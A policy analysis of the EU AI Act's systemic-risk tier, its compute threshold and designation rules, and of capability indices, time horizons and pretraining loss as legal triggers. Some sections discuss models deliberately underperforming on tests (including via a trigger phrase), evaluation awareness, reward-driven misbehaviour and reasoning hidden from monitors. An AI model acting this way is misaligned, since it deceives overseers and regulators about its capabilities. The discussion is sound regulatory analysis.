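The Act places a general-purpose model in its upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", if the model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for assessing them with benchmarks and other technical tools. Because this is difficult, it also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Under recital 111, the total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which answers one of the accounting questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute thresholds.

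Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP is evidence of high capability, but the legal standard is the capability itself. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still belong in the upper tier if it matched the best models in the world. Under California's SB 53, the model's performance would not affect its classification.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must start the procedure by notifying the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers reserve chips and choose their data well before a large training run, so they usually learn this early. In the earlier example of a 200-billion-parameter model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of settling on that size and amount of data.

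The provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline to respond. Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the guidelines the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so a provider that pointed only to strong safeguards would presumably fail.

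The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can do so when a provider has failed to notify it, or when a model below the compute threshold has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the top models. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports keeping this option open after release because people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

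*Annex XIII* (Prighter) lists the criteria for designation. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its estimated cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which the European Commission says can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

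The last criteria, which have no equivalent in American compute thresholds, concern how widely a model is used. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. A mediocre model in very wide use could therefore be a candidate for the upper tier, because a flaw in it would affect every product that depends on it.

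A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date.

The Commission can change both the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in the original law, which the Parliament or the member states can block. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant technological changes. The first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk.

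### A standard that moves with the frontier

Article 3(64) compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the capability standard rises without an amendment whenever the best models improve. GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models in 2023, but a company that trained an equally capable model today could reasonably argue that the model does not meet the definition.

One advantage of a relative standard is that it concentrates the duties on the few developers whose models can do things no earlier model could, which are the models regulators know least about. It also avoids a problem with the American supercomputer controls, which set thresholds that ordinary office machines eventually met.

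A model does not become less dangerous when a better one comes out. Suppose the best model of 2025 can help a novice make a toxin, and a small company trains an equally capable model in 2028. The 2025 model was in the Act's upper tier when it came out. The 2028 model could fall outside that tier, because it does not match the most advanced models of its time and may take well under 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have covered the 2028 model, because that version compared models with a fixed level of performance.

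Society will have had three years to prepare, so one more model with a common ability arguably adds little risk. This argument is good for software vulnerabilities, which companies can patch, but much weaker for biological weapons, where defences take longer to build and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The Commission could still designate the small company's model, but would first have to notice it.

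The definition also does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or how closely a model must match them. If one laboratory's model became far more capable than the rest, a strict reading would leave only that model in the upper tier. The Commission would probably not accept that reading, and the compute presumption makes the question less urgent.

The presumption uses a fixed threshold, though, and the field has moved well past it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest models in its latest count date from about mid-2025, so the real number is now almost certainly higher. The list includes GPT-4 and the French company Mistral's Large 2, both at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at 1.1 × 10²⁵.

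Many of these figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and in its own tests this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models close to the threshold could therefore be below it.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is 50 times the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold also quickly becomes less selective. Extrapolating from trends up to 2025, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. Kaplan has said that public estimates of Claude's compute have typically been too high, so the 2027 figure may be an overestimate.

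If the threshold rose in step with the largest training runs, the presumption would no longer cover most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier. In 2023 the threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute, and half of Grok 4's would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The frontier models below the new threshold would still meet the capability standard, but someone would have to show it with test results.

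The European Commission has indicated that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", by changing the number or adding further thresholds. Judging by the Claude models, no single compute figure can do this any longer. Leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ is probably the better choice for now, because it catches the efficient frontier models and the rebuttal procedure can exempt weaker ones. However, the Act reserves that procedure for exceptional cases, so it will be poorly suited to the task if dozens of ordinary models need it.

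### The added duties and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

In the upper tier, providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks and theft, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises. The Act describes these duties only briefly and does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

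The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

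That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, each provider writes a safety framework and considers four risks in every case: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the provider defines levels, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decides in advance which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, compares the results with those levels and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it before going ahead.

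The method comes largely from frameworks that developers had already written for themselves, so each company defines its own finer capability tiers within the Act's single upper tier. The AI Office can object if it finds them too lenient.

Under the Code, a provider has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. California's normal deadline is fifteen days for any critical safety incident.

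### Changes since 2025

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. SB 53 leaves open how to treat such companies. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, and very few companies will use that much compute on fine-tuning. The rule spares ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their needs, but it may also spare a small firm that removes an open model's safeguards, which takes very little compute.

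The omnibus did not change how the Act classifies models. The official consolidated text marks every passage that the omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus did widen the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission originally proposed putting the AI Office in charge of overseeing AI systems built on general-purpose models, partly so that developers would not face a different authority in each country.

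The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

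The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their added duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to an investigation, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026)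 connects his remark to incidents with OpenAI's agents.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most models in Epoch AI's count are that old, so the upper tier's duties do not yet fully apply to them.

### One model with two uses

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells an office assistant based on it, which a retailer buys to draft emails. The Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The developer may also have to make clear in the assistant's chat window that it is AI. Drafting emails is a minimal-risk use, so the retailer has almost no obligations.

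A year later the retailer's personnel manager starts pasting in CVs and asking the assistant to rank the applicants. The model and its tier are unchanged, but the use has moved from minimal to high-risk. The Act's exception for some minor tasks in the Annex III areas does not cover systems that profile people, such as a tool for ranking applicants.

The retailer may also have become a provider. The Act gives that role to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Lenhart and colleagues cite a similar example from Boine and Rolnick (2025), in which a teacher uses a language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the school has to produce the risk management and technical documentation that the Act requires of a software company. A retailer could hardly produce these for a model whose internal workings it had never seen, while the developer knows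 the model much better but cannot foresee every use.

As of December 2026, the retailer has none of these duties, because the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. Discrimination and data protection laws already apply to it.

If the model had instead been trained on 5 × 10²³ FLOP, its developer would be in the ordinary tier, unless the Commission designated the model, and would not have to evaluate systemic risks or report incidents. Nothing would change for the retailer, because drafting emails would still be minimal-risk and ranking applicants would still be high-risk. Using either model to judge applicants' emotions from interview videos would be prohibited today.

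### No tier for AGI

The Act has no tier for AGI or superintelligence, and it does not ban any level of capability. All nine prohibitions concern particular uses or outputs. The ban on "nudification" apps comes closest to a capability ban, since it covers systems that generate a certain kind of image, but it applies regardless of how generally capable those systems are.

A model that outperformed people at every cognitive task would be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, in the same tier as Mistral Large 2. Its provider could release it after meeting that tier's duties. The Commission could restrict or recall it because of the risks it posed, but not because of its capability alone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that built such a system and kept it for research would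 probably have few or no duties under the model tiers.

### What other jurisdictions took over

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has separate rules for uses and for large models. "High-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending and medical devices, require risk management and human oversight. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Further safety duties depend on training compute. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions on how advanced and risky the system is. Developers of systems that meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to respond to incidents.

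A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be presumed to be in the EU's upper tier but would fall outside South Korea's. The Korean law also has no prohibited tier. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

Few other places have gone as far as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer, including South Korea, Japan, Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. It looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these. But only 22 percent of the provisions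 were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

In their survey, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's duty to assess risks is probably not an exception, because the survey treats risk assessment and model evaluation separately. Bans on particular uses of a system were nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. Rules like the EU's use tiers have thus been much more common elsewhere than rules like its model tiers.

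That may matter less if developers apply EU rules everywhere, but the survey reports disagreement about whether they will. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and, at little cost, give the full documentation only to its European customers. Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view because the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for training that removes a dangerous ability than for filters and access rules, which a developer can easily switch off outside Europe.

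## Measures of general capability and whether a law could use them

In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so legislators who want to regulate capability need a better measure than compute. By late 2026 researchers and developers were discussing three general measures. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU don't use any of these measures as a trigger. But the EU's AI Act does call for benchmarks in assessing "high-impact capabilities", so the European Commission could probably cite an index as evidence without a change in the law.

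### How a capability index works

A law that relied on a single benchmark would soon be out of date. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that a model answering correctly cannot score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, and that companies have stopped reporting the result. A statute that set a tier at 85 percent would have covered the best model of 2023 and many ordinary models since.

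The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on any one test. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Ho and colleagues, which borrows item response theory from educational testing. Examiners use that theory to compare students who sat different papers. The input is a table of models and benchmarks with many gaps, since few models take every test. For each pair, the expected score is

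score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ability affects the expected score only through the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent.

Suppose the slope is 1 and model A scores 50 percent on an old benchmark. Its ability then equals that benchmark's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. On a newer benchmark A scores only 12 percent. That puts the newer benchmark's difficulty at 2, because 1 ÷ (1 + e²) is about 0.12. Model B has taken only the newer benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its ability is 2. The formula predicts that B would score about 88 percent on the old benchmark, which it has never taken. In practice, software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until they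 reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. As the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, models and benchmarks end up on the same scale, so a reader can see which tests have become too easy for a model.

One large advantage of a fixed index score over a compute threshold is that a model scoring 150 stays in the tier even if better algorithms let a developer reach that score with a tenth of the compute. The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 is similar in this respect.

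The scale is arbitrary, however. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so a number in a statute has no meaning unless the drafters specify which of the several versions of the index they are using. Anthropic, for example, adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones because too few results link the internal benchmarks to the public benchmarks. Adding new benchmarks and refitting the index can also shift old scores slightly, so a model just below a threshold might cross it without having changed. Legislators could freeze one version, but its benchmarks would eventually stop distinguishing between new models, as MMLU did.

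Testers also have to decide how to run the model. 凤凰网 reports that on Anthropic's version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and the OpenAI model as the public can use it, so the true gap may be smaller. This hardly matters for the EU's relative standard, which covers models that match the most advanced ones. The Fable line gained 4.7 points between June and August 2026, more than the gap between these three models, so the Commission could reasonably treat them as equals. The choice of configuration would matter much more under a fixed threshold of 178, which only Fable 5.2 exceeds on these scores, because it could change which models the law covers.

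### Saturated tests and deliberate underperformance

An index measures ability well only near the difficulty of its benchmarks. On a test of 200 questions with a slope of 1, a model with four wrong answers gets an estimated ability 3.9 units above the test's difficulty, and a model with one wrong answer gets 5.3. Those three extra correct answers raise the estimate by 1.4 units, while going from 100 to 103 correct answers raises it by only 0.06. At the top of the range, a few lucky guesses or badly written questions could therefore put a model in a different legal tier. Errors in the questions can also hold the estimate down. On a benchmark like MMLU, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5 percent and appear to be only 2.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

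Whoever runs the index needs to keep adding harder tests, and the models most relevant to a law have the fewest informative results.

A legal threshold gives developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones. In the example above, if the tier began at an ability of 1.5, model B would have to score below about 38 percent on the newer benchmark, instead of 50 percent, to stay out of it. It could do so by deliberately getting one question in eight wrong. The developer could arrange this crudely, by giving the model less time to think or no tools during the official test. It could also train the model to fail certain kinds of question unless the prompt contained a particular phrase.

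Kaplan thinks an index is fairly safe from developers deliberately lowering their scores. As 凤凰网 summarises his argument, a developer can make its score look worse only by selling a worse product or by misreporting, and auditors have a good chance of catching misreporting. This is persuasive for a released model, because outsiders can buy access and repeat the tests. It is weaker for a model that the company keeps for its own researchers, because making that model worse would not lose the company any customers.

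A model that recognises a test may also hold back without instructions from its developer. In one of Anthropic's audits, Fable 5.2 scored highest of four recent Claude models for awareness that it was being evaluated. Although this awareness doesn't show that it underperformed, a regulator would want testers to look for underperformance, for instance by briefly training the model on the test tasks to see whether its score jumps. Testers could also check how well the model's results fit the item-response formula. A model that is really weak misses hard questions first, so one that fails easy benchmarks and passes difficult ones will fit the formula badly.

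### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time, a unit that a legislator can understand without statistics. Its staff assemble tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to complete them. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks.

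The curve resembles the formula for the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability

1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

If h is 12 hours, the model succeeds at 92 percent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself may finish a 12-hour task in minutes or fail at it after days. A regulator who wanted reliable performance could choose the 80 percent horizon, which on this curve is 3 hours. A statute that mentioned "tasks of 12 hours" would therefore also need to specify the success rate.

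In early 2026 the best models reached the limit of what METR's task set could measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take humans instead of measuring it. If a law had set the threshold for its upper tier at 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above it.

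In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, so a regulator who needed to classify models a year from now would want tasks that take a person ten weeks.

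If three experts each completed 100 week-long tasks to calibrate them, the work would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. METR could publish the tasks so that developers could check their own classification, but developers could then train on them. The full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

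Even with enough long tasks, estimates of how long humans take to complete them are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This uncertainty is tolerable for forecasting the trend but a much bigger problem for a law. A factor of 2.3 is more than four months of progress at the current rate, and a developer could get its classification overturned by arguing about the skill of the people METR hired.

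Fithian also found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Legal tiers set at equal multiples of the time horizon would not represent equal steps in capability.

Models also did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of how well a model chooses a research direction, and even weaker evidence of whether it can help make a pathogen.

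### Pretraining loss

A base model, the product of pretraining, assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate", a developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over the text:

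L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token)

T is the number of tokens. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. The text must be held out, meaning the model did not train on it.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI development consists largely of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards. The metric could be used whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model.

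Pachocki also proposes "common limits". Developers would commit not to cross a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The industry would then set the next limit. He proposes this as an industry standard, not a law, and names no regulator or penalty.

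Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. This range is a forecast, and he gives no number for the proposed limit. At 0.693, near the middle of the range, a model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of one half, but nothing special has to happen at that point. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732.

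In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the unreleased model's successors improve at the newer rate, OpenAI will reach the top of Pachocki's window around February 2027 and the bottom in the spring. At the old rate, the top would have been almost a year and a half away.

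The evidence for the change of pace comes from few data points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. thezvi doubts that this explains the shape, but also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. According to 凤凰网, METR also found no matching acceleration in the capability index. A regulator could not simply convert a drop in loss into a gain in capability.

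### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

This is the central point of Kaplan's reply, which he published on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. The table gives his main comparisons, as 凤凰网 reports them. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so comparisons are valid only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
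| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure the loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator could therefore treat a low loss as evidence that a model is powerful, but could not conclude from a high loss that a model is weak.

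Earlier research had seemed more favourable. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on downstream tasks if their pretraining loss was the same. But the study held the training data and tokenization fixed and compared models at the same stage of training. Competing companies use different data and tokenization, and they now differ greatly in what they do after pretraining.

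*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit an equation that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap would thus leave 52 percent of the rate of progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

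Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies. There is good reason to expect more progress under a real cap than in his data, because the developers he studied were free to improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while a company under a cap would move researchers and chips from the first to the second. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 took less than a year, but it included the one-time invention of reasoning models and may be hard to repeat.

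Kaplan argues that this shift would also make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In an automated audit of four models that went through the same post-training, the ones with larger and stronger base models misbehaved less. Misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin, since Fable was also the model most aware of being tested. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more of their thinking without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan acknowledges this risk but thinks monitors can improve along with the models.

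### Tokenizers and units

Losses are also hard to compare across companies because each company uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 20 tokens, its model's loss is 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0 nats per token. If the second company's tokenizer splits it into 25, its model's loss is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. Under a law that prohibited losses below 0.9 per token, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue.

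On the day Pachocki's post appeared, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objected that a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

They are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the passage gives the same answer for both models. If the passage has 100 characters, each model's loss is 0.2 nats per character. Ivanov normalised his figures this way, and his result was nearly the same for web pages, code and other text.

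The companies would also have to measure loss on the same passage. Kaplan notes that each of them uses its own data and that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss figures fall from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. If a statute set a limit of 0.7 without specifying a unit and a text, Claude 1 would have crossed it three years before Pachocki wrote.

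Changing tokenizers could even make a company's own results hard to compare over time. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for this. Any legal definition would need to measure loss per byte on a common text that a neutral body chose and kept secret. The text would also need replacing now and then, because text leaks into training data and old code and old news would be easier for new models to predict.

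### Raising the loss on purpose

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how quickly AI may progress, published its own critique on 2 December. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite.

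Auditors would notice that trick, but much smaller changes would also work. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a token that makes up one percent of the test text, such as a particular way of indenting code. If the developer lowers this probability to one in a million, each occurrence adds 13.8 nats to the total loss instead of 0.7, and the average loss rises by 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.68, inside Pachocki's window, would appear to have a loss of 0.81. This would hide about ten months of progress at the current rate, and a few lines of code in the finished product could undo the change.

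A company might raise its model's measured loss without acting in bad faith. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) declines at the end of a run, and training on an objective other than predicting the next token. Either could raise the loss without harming the model after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues ask what would count as gaming if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once. A good auditor could read the training code and use some compute to try to recover hidden ability, but this would be an expert judgement that a court might find hard to review.

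Davidmanheim and Kaplan disagree about whether loss is harder to distort than an index. Davidmanheim thinks developers would find a base model's perplexity harder to distort than most other plausible metrics. Kaplan thinks it would be easier, because no customer pays for low pretraining loss, so a company loses nothing by making it look worse. Kaplan has the better argument about incentives, at least for models that a company intends to sell.

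The AI Futures Project's other main objection is that, while a limit was in force, researchers would go on finding better training methods without using them in large runs. If the limit ended, one company broke it, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated, a developer that returned to pretraining after one year could get as much from each chip as it would previously have got from six. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also restricted this research.

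They support the proposal anyway, arguing that even a temporary delay provides more time and that a first standard can be amended when someone abuses it. They also consider two of the problems Pachocki himself listed to be minor: the lack of a link to specific tests and the unknown lowest possible loss. Their reason is that these problems affect when to slow down, and the group thinks the time is now. Their view depends heavily on having a third party to settle disputes, and Pachocki does not name one.

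### Before and after training

A limit on development has to use a measure that is available before the model is finished. Compute fits best, because a company plans it before the run starts. Pretraining loss is second best, because developers can forecast it from smaller runs and measure it at any point during pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that produced the largest jumps in Kaplan's table. Loss measured partway through a run must still be interpreted carefully, since it usually drops in the last part of the run as the learning rate declines.

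An index score or a time horizon is available only late in a model's development. A developer can test a base model on some benchmark questions, but the result understates what the model will do after post-training and with tools. Testers could examine saved versions during reinforcement learning, and a law could order a pause if a score passed the limit. By then, though, the developer may have largely built the dangerous model, and anyone who stole its weights would have it. These measures work better as conditions for release or internal use than as limits on training.

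Judged by California's criteria for a workable trigger, loss gives developers good advance notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. Calculating it requires the base model's probabilities for each token, which the leading companies do not normally make public. An index is easier to verify, since anyone can test a released model, but it gives developers little advance notice because nobody knows a model's score before training it.

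Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators with employee-level access would check the figures for unreleased models. He links this to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, which would give testers time to produce the slower measurements. Like Pachocki's limits, these are proposed commitments by developers.

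A legislature could borrow part of the design by requiring companies to report each model's loss on a secret government text, and requiring full tests if the loss fell below a set level. Regulators would also need the power to demand the same tests of any other model; otherwise the law would have required them for GPT-4.5 but not for o3. If a score had a wide margin of error, the law could treat the model as covered unless the developer showed that the whole interval lay below the threshold. Opus 4.6 would then have been treated as above a 20-hour threshold, and Anthropic would have had a reason to pay for more precise tests.

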